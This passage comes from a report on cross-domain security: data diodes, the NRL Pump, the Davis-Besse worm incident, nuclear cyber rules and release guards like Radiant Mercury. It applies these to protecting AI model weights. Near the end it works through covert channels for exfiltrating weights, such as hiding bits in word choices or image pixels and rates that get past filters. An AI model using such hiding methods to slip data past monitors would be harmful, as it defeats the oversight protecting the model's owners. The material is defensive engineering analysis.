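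A designer can reduce the leak further with a larger buffer or a longer average, but a larger buffer needs more memory, and a longer average responds more slowly to real changes in the high side's workload. Kang and Moskowitz suggest lengthening the delays as the buffer fills, for instance basing them on twice the high side's average response time when the buffer is 80 percent full and three times when it is 90 percent full. This makes it harder to signal by filling the buffer, but also slows legitimate traffic whenever the high side falls behind. In a later analysis of buffer size, Moskowitz and Kang found that a standard queueing model underestimated how much buffer space the Pump needs.

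### From algorithm to network device

The first design was for one sender and one receiver. Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996), in *A network pump*, extended it to networks, where the device must also divide capacity fairly among many connections and resist denial-of-service attacks. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, designed the network version as a single hardware box with a connection to each of the two networks and a third to an administrator's workstation.

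The Pump keeps its buffer in memory that survives a power failure. In the 1993 design, message numbers prevent duplicates after a crash. If the Pump stored a message but crashed before acknowledging it, the low side sends the message again. The Pump then recognizes the number and acknowledges the message without storing a second copy.

Programs called wrappers run on computers in each network and translate between applications and the Pump. Bugs or malware in the wrappers don't affect secrecy, because the Pump returns only simple acknowledgments. For the same reason, the Pump suits only applications that need very little information back from the receiver. It can be used to copy a database to the high side, which the NRL team planned to demonstrate with commercial Sybase databases, but not to run a search that returns its results to the low side.

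The Pump also cannot act as a general router. If any low-side program could try to connect to any high-side program, malware could learn which high-side programs exist by seeing which attempts succeeded. By 1997, Kang and colleagues had studied the algorithm's leaks in normal operation, but not while the Pump was setting up connections, handling errors or recovering from a failure. They were building a prototype to look for leaks in those conditions, such as signs of how many connections were active. In a retrospective on the Pump's first decade, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck discussed difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

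### No return path, or a small one

Stevens describes the diode as a Pump whose acknowledgment channel has been reduced to zero. The difference matters most during failures. If the high side crashes, a sender using a diode keeps transmitting, and the data may be lost. With a Pump, the buffer fills, acknowledgments stop and the sender waits. But the missing acknowledgments also reveal something about the high side's state to the low side, so the Pump can't provide this benefit without some leakage.

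Stevens also expected a Pump to be significantly harder to evaluate than an optical diode. The Pump's software has to communicate with both networks, control the delays and send nothing back except acknowledgments. The limit on how much data it can leak holds only while that software works correctly. An attacker who took over the Pump would have a two-way link between the networks.

Whether a leak of 10 bits per second is acceptable depends on the secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that a channel's capacity does not sufficiently measure the threat it poses. At 10 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 26 seconds, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years. Even the unprotected channel in the example, at 1,000 bits per second, would take about 250 years to leak the same terabyte. For a network that holds weights, the timing of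 acknowledgments on an import link therefore endangers keys and passwords much more than the weights.

The simple diode is still on the market. BAE Systems now sells the Interactive Link range. The "Data Pump" applications in the company's *ILink* share the NRL device's name but run over a one-way diode.

### An import service for classified clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers transfers into classified networks as a cloud service. It opened an air-gapped region for Top Secret work in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. Customers who build software or collect data on ordinary AWS systems need a way to move it into those regions.

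AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes AWS Diode, a service for this purpose. Customers control transfers through a programming interface and hold the data being transferred in S3, Amazon's standard file storage. The service runs entirely on Amazon's infrastructure, but customers can also use it from their own data centers through S3. According to AWS, the main advantage is that customers avoid the cost and staffing needed to run their own cross-domain equipment.

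The 2020 description lists the government assessments the service has passed but does not explain what enforces the direction of flow. The name doesn't establish that the service uses an optical diode, so a customer has to rely on Amazon and the government's assessors.

In December 2020, AWS Diode existed only to support the US government. A commercial company could use it to supply the government with data or services, but not to bring data into its own protected network. AWS's *DoD CC SRG* still lists it among the services authorized for US defense work.

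## Nuclear plants and industrial control systems: data out, commands barred

On January 25, 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and flooded its network, disabling two systems that operators used to monitor the reactor. It did not steal anything. Nuclear plants use one-way links mainly to prevent this kind of disruption. The links let readings out, which is an acceptable risk, but block outside traffic from reaching the computers that run the plant.

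### How Slammer got in

Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database software. *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to plant operators, traces the worm's route and describes how it spread. An infected server sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began doing the same. The packets used UDP, so the worm needed no reply from its targets. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

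FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, had a corporate firewall that blocked the port Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased T1 line into the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company and crossed the T1 line into that network. From there it moved to the plant's operations network, according to a news report reposted on the mailing list Information Security News.

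The worm's traffic then clogged the plant network until the computers could not communicate. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a computerized panel of critical readings, which stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. An analog backup to the display panel kept working. Slammer existed only in memory, so staff removed it by shutting down the infected server, which they patched before reconnecting.

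The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the worm had not affected the plant's control and protection functions. CBS News reported that the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel.

In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Congressman Edward Markey (2003) disputed the claim that the two systems did not affect safety. He suggested that regulators had introduced the display panel because monitoring equipment failed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He also asked whether staff could have safely shut down the infected server while the reactor was operating, and noted that a future worm could infect a plant with fuel still in its reactor. The NRC's account explains why this infection did little harm but does not answer Markey's question about an operating reactor. Operators of a running reactor would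 still have had the automatic protection systems and the analog backup, but would have lost their main computerized view of the plant for hours.

FirstEnergy responded by installing a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and requiring staff to document every external connection. An export diode in the same place would also have stopped the worm, without anyone having to configure it to block the right port. A diode pointing the other way might have let Slammer in, because one unanswered packet was enough to infect a server. But if the consultant's T1 line had ended inside the plant network, it would have bypassed a diode just as it bypassed the earlier firewall. The NRC had warned operators about such connections in February 2002, but FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers.

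### What the US rule requires

The news site OODA Loop (2003) quoted the NRC as saying that its regulations required safety-related systems "to be isolated or have send-only communication". The current cybersecurity rule for large conventional reactors, 10 CFR 73.54, is broader. It covers computers and networks that support safety, security or emergency preparedness, as well as support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions.

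The rule requires operators to show with "high assurance" that they have adequately protected these computers and networks against cyberattacks. They must plan for attacks up to the design basis threat, the NRC's definition of the adversary a plant must withstand. The rule covers attacks that corrupt or expose data, deny access to it or disrupt equipment. It also calls for defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not compromise the plant. It specifies the result but lets operators choose the method, so it does not require a diode.

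The provision for diodes comes from Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one method that NRC staff accept for meeting the rule. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) states, "Regulatory guides are not NRC regulations and compliance with them is not required." The original 2010 edition of the guide also let operators use other methods that satisfied the rule. But the rule requires each operator to write and carry out a cybersecurity plan, so an operator that puts the guide's architecture into its plan must build it.

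The NRC issued Revision 1 of the guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in February 2023 and had proposed a second revision by June 2026. The NRC's February 2022 draft of Revision 1 describes an acceptable design with five levels of security, numbered from 4 down to 0. It explicitly assigns systems only to Level 4. It compares the other levels to the rings of physical security around a plant, with the caveat that a system's level does not always match its location.

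| Level | Comparable physical area | What the draft places there | Link to the next level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | Safety and security systems, other systems important to safety, and their essential support equipment | One-way, outward |
| 3 | Protected area | Not specified | One-way, outward |
| 2 | Owner-controlled area | Not specified | Monitored and restricted, but not necessarily one-way |
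| 1 | Corporate accessible area | Not specified | Monitored and restricted, but not necessarily one-way |
| 0 | Public area | Not specified | None |

The draft's central rule is that "[o]nly one-way data flow is allowed from Level 4 to Level 3," with the same restriction between Levels 3 and 2. For these links, it prefers hardware with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. But it also says operators should block connections started from a lower level unless they have justified an exception and analyzed the risk. These exceptions make the architecture less strict than the central rule suggests, and an operator who grants them gives up some of the protection.

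Under the draft, a diode alone does not satisfy the requirement for defense in depth. An attacker can bypass it by tampering with equipment before delivery, using a wireless connection, bringing in a storage device or entering the building, so critical equipment behind a diode still needs malware detection, access controls and recovery plans. The draft also tells operators to inspect each critical device in person and trace every connection to its end. This inspection might find a forgotten vendor line that is missing from the network diagram.

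A newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, offers an alternative for other reactor designs and requires "reasonable assurance" instead of high assurance. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed broad revisions to US nuclear security rules, which the NRC described as replacing prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. The cybersecurity rule is already performance-based.

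### Copying a plant database to the office

Industrial plants commonly store their readings in a historian, a database of time-stamped measurements. Engineers use it to look for worn equipment and managers use it to track output, but neither group needs to control the plant. An export diode can maintain a copy of the historian on the business network for both groups to use.

A plant with 10,000 sensors, each producing a 20-byte record every second, would generate 200 kilobytes (1.6 megabits) of data per second. That is less than 0.2 percent of a gigabit diode's capacity.

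1. The historian collects the readings inside the plant.
2. Software on the plant side of the diode logs in to the historian as an ordinary user and asks for new records. This exchange is two-way, but it stays inside the plant.
3. The software numbers the records, adds repair data and sends them through the diode.
4. Software on the business side checks the numbers and writes the records to a second database.
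5. Office staff search the second database, and their queries never reach the plant.

The office copy can fall behind or develop gaps without anyone in the plant knowing. The data rate is low enough that the sender can retransmit each hour's records at the end of the hour, which doubles the traffic to only 3.2 megabits per second. Replacing a lost copy takes longer, because a full year of readings is about 6.3 terabytes and would take 14 hours to send at a full gigabit per second. Someone inside the plant would also have to start the transfer. Office staff who want readings from a sensor whose data is not exported have to ask a colleague inside the plant.

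An intruder on the business network could read the copy, delete it or fill it with false readings, but the plant's operators would still see the original. The diode therefore gives less protection to people who rely on the copy. It also does not check whether the data leaving the plant is true. Chan and Zhou point out that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, showed how a compromised device could hide malicious activity from the station supervising it. If malware falsifies the readings before the historian stores them, the diode will export the false readings.

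Chan and Zhou describe a similar arrangement for the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems that monitor and operate widely spread equipment on electricity grids, such as circuit breakers and transformers. A diode can send readings from an old SCADA system to newer systems that also collect data from household meters and vehicle chargers. Analysts can combine the data to locate faults or plan capacity. If they decide the SCADA system needs a change, they tell its operators, who make the change themselves.

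### What still has to go in

Operators cannot run a plant indefinitely if data can only leave it. They need software patches, help from equipment vendors and new setpoints, the target values that controllers are set to maintain. Any method of getting these past an export diode also gives attackers a possible way in.

Setpoints are the easiest to handle because they are only a few numbers. A scheduler can telephone a new target for power output, and an operator can type it in. An attacker on the business network cannot send commands directly but could alter the scheduler's data so that the scheduler requests a harmful target. The operator can check the request against the plant's own instruments and refuse a value outside the safe range. This works for a few changes a day but would not work for equipment that needs adjusting every second from outside.

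Patches are too large to type, so staff usually have to carry them in on storage media. Under the NRC's draft guide, updates to equipment behind a diode must contain no known malware and must arrive unaltered. A plant could scan the file with several products on an isolated machine, check the vendor's digital signature and test the patch on spare equipment before installing it. But scanners can miss new malware, and a signature does not help if an attacker tampered with the software before the vendor signed it. Maintenance laptops carry the same risk because technicians connect them directly to the controllers. Malware that gets in this way can send data to the attacker through the export diode, although any new instructions would have to come in on the next drive or laptop.

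A reversible gateway avoids the need to carry media by hand by changing the direction of a one-way link for a limited time. If the link points out of the plant all day and into it for ten minutes each night, an attacker could send instructions at night and receive the results the next day. This rules out an ordinary remote login, which needs responses within seconds, but still allows about 30 exchanges a month, with which a patient state could do a lot. The short window also does little to limit the amount of malware sent, because a gigabit link can carry 75 gigabytes in ten minutes. If software on either network can change the direction or extend the window, an intruder may be able to do the same, so a timer or physical switch that neither network can reach is safer.

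A plant could also add a permanent reverse channel, but Chan and Zhou consider it "highly uncertain" whether a diode would then keep its advantages over a firewall. A narrow channel that accepts only numbers within a fixed range would be much safer than one that accepts files, but with either, the plant would depend on the software that checks the incoming data.

Vendor support is harder, because a specialist may want to try a command, see the result and choose the next one. A temporary two-way link makes this possible, but it lets an attacker who controls the vendor's computer do the same and leave behind a program that keeps running after the link is disconnected. The link may also stay in place after the job is finished. The T1 line at Davis-Besse served a consultant, and the people responsible for the plant's computers did not know that it bypassed the firewall.

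The plant can instead send a copy of its screens through the export diode to the specialist, who tells a technician on site by telephone what to type. The arrangement resembles Starlight, with a person in place of the keyboard switch. It is slower than a remote login and needs a competent technician, but the technician can question an instruction that looks wrong.

### Guidance and adoption outside nuclear power

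The third revision of SP 800-82, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on industrial control systems, also recommends unidirectional gateways for sending data from a high-security industrial network to an ordinary business network, according to OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*. OPSWAT sells such gateways, and it overstates the legal force of the nuclear guidance by saying that Regulatory Guide 5.71 "mandates" isolation.

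The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, publishes guidance called CI Fortify that asks infrastructure operators to prepare for disconnection. *How Garland Technology Supports ASD's CI Fortify Guidance* (Burt, 2026) describes the guidance's two objectives. Operators should be able to maintain critical services while their vital systems are isolated for up to three months, and to rebuild those systems completely if they can no longer trust them. Burt works for Garland Technology, which also sells diodes.

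Three months of isolation would show which inbound connections a plant needs. Under the Australian guidance, operators should map their links to vendors, cloud services, and shared services such as login, backup and network time. A plant might run for weeks without patches but fail within hours if its computers could not verify logins. Operators can remove such dependences before installing a diode by keeping local copies of these services. To rebuild without the outside network, the plant would also need trusted copies of its software, stored where an attacker could not alter them.

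During isolation, operators still have to watch for faults and unauthorized connections, and outside analysts may need the monitoring data. According to Burt, the agency advises considering diodes or other cross-domain solutions where information must move between critical and non-critical networks. This advice is not a general requirement to install them. The agency also warns that applications that need replies will fail across a diode, so alarms, logs and copies of network traffic are the easiest data to export.

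Diodes remain uncommon in most industries. Story and den Besten found that the main users are nuclear plants and governments handling classified information, although vendors also describe customers in other sectors. Story and den Besten cite an industry report that found fewer organizations had adopted diodes than other cybersecurity technologies, and suggested that diodes' "reputation for complexity and cost" might be the reason.

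### When a diode is too restrictive

A diode's owner has to buy the device and also have someone available on site to install patches and carry out a vendor's instructions. A nuclear plant already has operators and technicians present around the clock. Even if diodes were cheaper, a water company with dozens of small, unstaffed pumping stations would still have to send someone out for tasks it now does remotely.

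Chan and Zhou raise the more basic objection that a modern electricity grid may need data to travel both ways between its control systems and other networks. They do not think having people relay messages is the best way to do this. A diode also does nothing about a compromised device already on the control network. Old SCADA equipment often cannot check who sent a command, so a hijacked device can impersonate the control center and tell a circuit breaker to open.

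One proposed alternative is to install a more powerful computer, called a protection agent, alongside the old devices. These devices usually share one communication line, so the agent can monitor every command sent on it. The control center also sends the agent an authenticated copy of each genuine command over a separate, secure link. If a command on the shared line has no matching copy, the agent treats it as false and tries to cancel its effects. This allows two-way operation and can detect attacks from inside. But the agent has to act quickly enough to prevent damage, and an attacker who takes it over can stop it from raising the alarm.

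The two defenses work best in different places. A diode cannot sit between a control center and a substation that must receive its commands, but it can sit at the edge of the network that contains them. The agent can then monitor for false commands inside that boundary. Diodes also suit old equipment that cannot run modern encryption or is rarely patched, because they require no changes to the equipment and need little maintenance.

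The main reply to the complaint about lost remote support is that an attacker wants the same access as the vendor. A permanent remote login saves a plant money on travel and repairs, but the plant must always trust the vendor's computers. For a reactor, where an intrusion could contribute to a serious accident and staff are already on site, the extra work of doing without remote access is easy to justify. For a small pumping station with manual controls and little potential for harm, a well-managed firewall and a remote connection that staff switch on only when needed may be the better choice.

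### Sabotage and theft

An AI company that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly could still have its model stolen, because an export diode would stop an outside attacker from using the link for sabotage but not for theft. The nuclear precedent applies directly to equipment that an attacker might want to damage but whose readings are not very sensitive, such as a data center's power and cooling systems.

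A diode protecting model weights has to let data in and block it from leaving, so the network needs exceptions for outgoing data, whereas a nuclear plant needs them for incoming data. The plant's patches arrive occasionally from known vendors, and staff can spend days testing each one. A commercial model produces answers continuously for customers whom the company may not know and who expect a response within seconds. Careful manual handling, as with a plant's patches, could work for occasional research results, but not for a public service.

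An AI company would have to change even the procedure for carrying in patches. At a nuclear plant, the main risk is what a drive brings in, and the technician can take the drive home afterwards. A drive connected to a weight network might leave with a terabyte of stolen weights, so the company would have to use media that machines on the network can read but not write to, or keep and destroy every drive that enters.

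## Release guards and human review: letting selected data out of classified networks

A release guard lets selected data out of a classified network after checking it and, if necessary, altering it. It is the closest precedent for an AI system that must keep its weights secret while answering questions. It is a trusted exception to the Bell-LaPadula rule against writing data to a lower classification level.

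Lockheed Martin developed one such guard, Radiant Mercury, in 1992. By the end of 2010, it supported US and allied users at more than 400 sites, according to Lockheed Martin (2010). The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) put the number of fielded systems at 660, and Lockheed Martin (2015) announced Navy contracts worth up to $90 million for five more years of support. The Navy's separate development budget for Radiant Mercury was due to end in fiscal year 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). Users' fees had covered much of the system's cost, so the end of that budget does not mean the system was retired.

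### How a ship report gets out

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course, speed, destination and cargo over a radio system called AIS. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected these broadcasts, but most US forces had only Secret clearance and could not see the agency's more highly classified records. Before releasing a record, staff had to delete anything that hinted at the NSA's sources and methods, a process called sanitization. They could not do this by hand because 1.2 million records arrived each day, according to a March 2006 NSA newsletter that Edward Snowden leaked and that The Intercept reproduces in *Info on Ships Is Now Available to the SECRET-Level Warfighter* (2018). At ten seconds per record, reviewing one day's records would take more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Radiant Mercury sanitized the records automatically and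 forwarded them to users such as the Navy and Coast Guard in close to real time.

*Automatic information sanitizer*, a US patent application (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), describes how such a guard works. It does not name Radiant Mercury but probably describes that system or something close to it, though later versions may differ. The granted patent (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2007) belongs to Lockheed Martin, and the Navy's description of Radiant Mercury includes a message-parsing component with almost the same name as the one in the application.

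Suppose a report gives a ship's identity, exact position, course and speed, the time of intercept, the name of the system that collected the signal, and an analyst's remark.

1. An input module receives the report over the high side's network and assembles it into a complete message.
2. A parser looks up the specification for that message format, splits the report into fields and checks each field's length and permitted characters. A speed containing letters would fail.
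3. The system reads the report's classification label and compares it with the levels that the operator has set for the incoming and outgoing channels.
4. It searches the report for "dirty words", such as code names.
5. It applies rules to individual fields. Here, they delete the time of intercept, the collecting system and the remark, and round the position to a tenth of a degree. The system can prepare a different version for each group of recipients.
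6. The system builds a new message from the remaining values, in the format that the recipient's computers use.
7. A separate output guard checks the new message against its own release rules and confirms that the format and classification markings are correct.
8. A "downgrader" moves the message to an output module, which sends it over the low side's network.

People approve the rules in advance and the system applies them to every message, so no person approves this report individually. The Navy's plans for Radiant Mercury also included software for managing logs and condensing audit records, which would let staff check afterwards what had left the network.

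The output guard in step 7 can catch a mistake in the field rules, such as a deletion that someone forgot to switch on. But the operator derives the guard's rules and the field rules from the same security guidance, so if that guidance omits a sensitive field, both sets may let it through.

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department briefing, contrasts this process with a firewall. A cross-domain solution allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and filters the content of each. It does not forward network packets.

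The NSA had to process 1.2 million records a day, about 14 per second on average, but this figure doesn't measure how much Radiant Mercury could handle. Lockheed Martin claimed in 2010 that the latest version was up to ten times faster than earlier ones, but gave no speed for either. In *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, a US Army survey, Arnold (2016) found no performance figures for Radiant Mercury. One organization's trust in a guard to release data also doesn't settle whether another will approve it for that use. Arnold reported that an Army command appeared to have certified Radiant Mercury only for moving data from unclassified to classified networks, and expected approval for the opposite direction to be difficult but possible.

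### Why fixed formats are easier to check

Brown and colleagues consider automatic release most suitable where the message format is tightly controlled, the system can delete any free text, and people understand which fields are sensitive. Ship reports meet all three conditions. An operator can list the fields to delete, or list the fields to keep and have the system delete the rest. A list of fields to keep is safer, because the system will delete any field later added to the format until the operator adds it to the list.

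A fixed format also limits how much data malware can smuggle out. A position rounded to a tenth of a degree has about 6.5 million possible values, and a whole-number speed below 100 knots has 100. Malware that falsified both fields could hide at most about 29 bits in each report. At 1.2 million reports a day, that is about 4.4 megabytes daily, so smuggling out a terabyte would take more than 600 years. Recipients would also notice ships jumping around the globe. Malware that altered only the last digit of each position would be harder to notice but would leak much less.

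Free text has no comparable list of permitted values. A word search can find a code name, but it will let through "we heard the submarine's propeller as it left port", which reveals that someone was listening. It may also block a harmless sentence because it contains an ordinary word that is also a code name. Earlier automated systems could hold back a whole message because of one forbidden word. Brown and colleagues' system can remove just that word, which lets more useful information through, along with anything sensitive that the rest of the sentence reveals.

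Image files contain some text that a machine can check, such as the date and classification, but the picture itself is harder to check. Brown and colleagues call image data "inscrutable". One version of their system separates it from the text by size, leaves it on disk and applies the rules only to the text. This also saves memory, since some image files exceed two gigabytes, but the picture passes through without any check of its content. According to the Navy, Radiant Mercury could process image messages and other unformatted files only "with the aid of a reliable human reviewer".

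Office files can contain hidden material. A document may keep deleted text in its revision history, a presentation may include speaker notes, and a cropped photograph may still be stored whole. GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises government agencies to convert files that cross a domain boundary in either direction, for example by turning a Word document into a PDF, a presentation into a series of JPEG images, or a spreadsheet into a plain table of values. GCSB recommends this mainly to stop malicious content, but it also helps with hidden data, because a JPEG of a slide has no place for the speaker notes. The new file can still carry unwanted material, such as columns that the original spreadsheet did not display.

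Conversion is also unreliable against data that malware has hidden in the visible content. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million color values. Malware could store 375 kilobytes by changing the last bit of each value, with no visible difference to the image. Saving the image as a JPEG would destroy much of the data hidden this way, but an attacker could use an encoding designed to survive the conversion.

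### What a human reviewer can and cannot see

Arnold says the standard way to move data out of a classified network is often for staff to carry it by hand. A designated security officer has to review the data first. Radiant Mercury has an "Information Review Process" for unformatted data. In Brown and colleagues' design, a rule can send a particular message to the operator for review.

Software can show the reviewer material not visible on the page. Boeing's *Categorize, Identify and Programmatically extract Hidden Entities and Resolve* describes a program, CIPHER, that searches Office documents, PDFs, emails, images and ZIP files for hidden data and for phrases the user chooses. It produces an audit log with links to each finding and can remove what it finds. Boeing lists the NSA among its buyers. The reviewer still has to decide whether the visible text gives away a secret, and may miss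 hidden data that the program was not designed to detect.

Arnold cites anecdotal evidence that security officers tend to withhold data when they are unsure. This protects secrets but also holds back information that could safely be released. Neither Arnold nor the Navy's budget documents report how often reviewers wrongly release or withhold material, so these sources can't be used to measure how much protection human review adds.

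Brown and colleagues generally require two people to change the sanitization rules: one proposes the change and another approves it. One bad rule could affect every later message. An organization could apply the same requirement to individual releases, so that a dishonest reviewer could not approve a file alone. A second reviewer helps less with hidden data. If each reviewer independently missed 10 percent of problems, together they would miss 1 percent. But if their software did not display hidden text, both would miss it.

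The reviewer also has to see the same file that leaves. Malware on the reviewer's computer could display a harmless document while sending a different one to the guard. To prevent this, the reviewer could use a separate, trusted computer that records a fingerprint of the approved file. The guard would then reject any file with a different fingerprint. Any file conversion has to happen before the review, because it would change the fingerprint.

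### The AC-4 controls

NIST, the US standards institute, covers these safeguards in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for government systems. Control AC-4 requires a system to enforce approved rules on where information may flow, and its numbered enhancements add more specific requirements. Enhancements 3 to 32 mainly address the needs of cross-domain systems, according to Open Security Architecture, which reproduces the text.

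| Enhancement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AC-4(5) | Limit which types of data may be embedded in others |
| AC-4(7) | Enforce one-way flows with hardware |
| AC-4(8) | Filter data, and block, strip, modify or quarantine it after a filter failure |
| AC-4(9) | Have people review specified flows under specified conditions |
| AC-4(14) | Use filters that require fully defined formats, restricting both structure and content |
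| AC-4(15) | Check transfers for unsanctioned information and stop any that contain it |
| AC-4(27) | Use redundant, independent filters for each data type |
| AC-4(28) | Arrange filters in a single sequence |
| AC-4(29) | Make sure filters finish without errors and run in the correct order |
| AC-4(31) | Keep data that fails a check out of the receiving domain |

Several of these requirements address ways a file could get past an otherwise working filter. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines* warns that parallel filters for the same type of data could let an item bypass a check. Its *AC-4(29) Filter Orchestration Engines* says the required order covers manual steps as well as automated ones, which can ensure that a person reviews the final version of a file. An item that fails a check should also stay out of the receiving network, because it could corrupt the system there, according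 to its *AC-4(31) Failed Content Transfer Prevention*.

Compliance with AC-4 guarantees less than the list might suggest, because each organization fills in important details. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *AC-4(9)*, the organization chooses which flows people must review and under what conditions. The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-4(15)* also lets the organization define "unsanctioned information". Tenable's *Detection of Unsanctioned Information*, which contains an older version of this requirement, gives malicious code and dirty words as examples. An AI company could add model weights to its definition, but its filter would still have to recognize weights that malware had disguised as something else.

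### Two diodes around a filter

Arnold notes that when a second diode carries data out, data enters and leaves at separate points that staff can control tightly. He says industry uses this arrangement to stream video and audio from secure networks.

Suppose a user on the low side wants to query a database on the high side. The request crosses an inbound diode and passes through a filter before reaching the database. The answer passes through another filter and leaves through an outbound diode. Each boundary also has a protocol break.

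Neither side can open a connection through a filter, because a connection requires packets to travel both ways along the same path. An attacker on the low side can send requests to the inbound filter but cannot send packets to the outbound filter to look for flaws. Malware on the high side might exploit a flaw in the outbound filter but could not receive instructions along the outbound path. An attacker could still hide instructions in valid requests and receive stolen data in valid answers.

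*Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes a research prototype of this kind that Cliche, Brock and colleagues built in 2026. It has two one-way links, pointing in opposite directions, on a single programmable chip. Each link has two blocks of memory with a validator between them. The validator reads data from one block and checks whether it follows the grammar of JSON, a common text format for structured data. If it does, the validator copies it to the other block; otherwise, it discards the data and clears both blocks. Because the links are circuits in a programmable chip and not fibers, someone who could reprogram the chip might be able to reverse them.

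Cliche and colleagues report that the prototype was up to seven times faster than ordinary networking for short messages. Their performance tests used only valid JSON, so they did not measure how reliably the prototype rejects bad data. The validator can check up to 24 megabits per second, which is slow for a data center but could still let a terabyte out in under four days. A check of JSON grammar would not detect stolen weights, because malware could encode them as a long string of letters inside a valid JSON file. A stricter filter that allowed only certain fields and values would leave much less room to hide weights.

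Some commercial guards restrict replies in other ways. Deep-Secure's *Deep Secure® iX Guards* describes a product that combines a protocol break with checks on requests and responses. Deep-Secure says that matching responses to requests stops attackers from using legitimate responses to carry covert messages. Matching does prevent unrequested replies, but a genuine reply can still contain hidden data. Isode says in *Boundary Guards* that its M-Guard can acknowledge a transfer without adding any other information, to avoid a covert channel. But the timing of an acknowledgment can still carry a message, as the NRL Pump's designers showed.

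### Applying a release guard to model output

A guard could handle a model's answers much as Radiant Mercury handles ship reports. It could accept only plain text with a fixed set of characters, and limit the length of each answer and the number released each day. These checks cap how much data can leak, whatever the text contains. If each answer may contain 2,000 characters from a set of 64, each character carries at most 6 bits and each answer at most 1.5 kilobytes. A million answers a day could then carry 1.5 gigabytes, so leaking a terabyte would take about 22 months. A copy one-tenth that size, which RAND advises planning for, would take just over two months.

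At that rate, the answers would be gibberish, which another filter could easily catch. To avoid detection, malware would have to hide data in answers that read normally. For example, it could write "big" to signal a 0 and "large" to signal a 1. An answer with 100 such choices could carry 100 bits. A million answers a day would leak 12.5 megabytes, so even the smaller copy would take about 22 years. At 100 million answers a day, it would take only 80 days. The attacker would also have to collect the answers, which would be difficult if they went to many unrelated customers but easier if he controlled many accounts or the network carrying the traffic.

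A text filter cannot rule out such a code, because both words are correct and either could be the model's normal choice. A human reviewer would see an ordinary sentence. The company could run the same model on a second machine and compare the answers, but that machine would hold another copy of the weights and need the same protection. The company could also use other software to reword every answer, which would scramble the code but might change the meaning. Rewording would not work well for computer programs or lists of numbers, which have to be exact.

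Most of Radiant Mercury's checks are for sensitive details that an honest analyst may include in a report for colleagues with the right clearance. The guard removes these details, such as code names and collection methods, before the report goes to anyone else. A model's ordinary answers do not include its weights, so a guard protecting the weights has no equivalent field to delete or word to search for. It instead has to stop malware or an insider from deliberately hiding the weights in an answer.

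Even a guard that removed all hidden data would not stop every kind of theft. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) include a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them to train an imitation or work out how the original was made. Those outputs could be legitimate answers that would pass a guard's checks. For the weights themselves, the draft specifies a physical limit on outbound bandwidth at the edge of the weight enclave, which works regardless of what the data means.

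## How governments test and approve cross-domain products

In the United States, a guard for classified networks must pass one set of tests in a laboratory and another at the site where it will run. A military board then decides whether it may carry data. X-ARBITOR, a guard developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor Peraton, passed the laboratory tests in 2021. It succeeds ISSE, which had been in service since 1995 according to *Cross-domain Transfer*, an article from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center.

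### The design rules in Raise the Bar

The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office writes the security requirements for cross-domain products and oversees their testing. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those sold for export, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) dates the current strategy to November 2017 and describes earlier products as deficient in development, deployment and use. Green Hills Software, an operating-system vendor, dates the first published standards to 2018. Since January 2022, a White House memorandum has required agencies to report their progress toward meeting the standards, including any funding shortfalls that hinder it.

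Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* sums up the design principles as RAIN: redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Suppose an officer sends a presentation from a Secret network to an unclassified one. "Redundant" means a second safeguard remains if one filter fails. "Always invoked" means the guard checks the file even if it comes from a general's account. "Independent" means the filters don't share a weakness. Two filters that open the file with the same software library are redundant but not independent, because one flaw in the library could defeat both. "Non-bypassable" means no cable, service port or software setting lets the file go around the filters.

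The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) applies the idea of independence to whole guards. If data has to pass from an unclassified network to a Secret one and then to a Top Secret one, the policy recommends considering a different product for each crossing.

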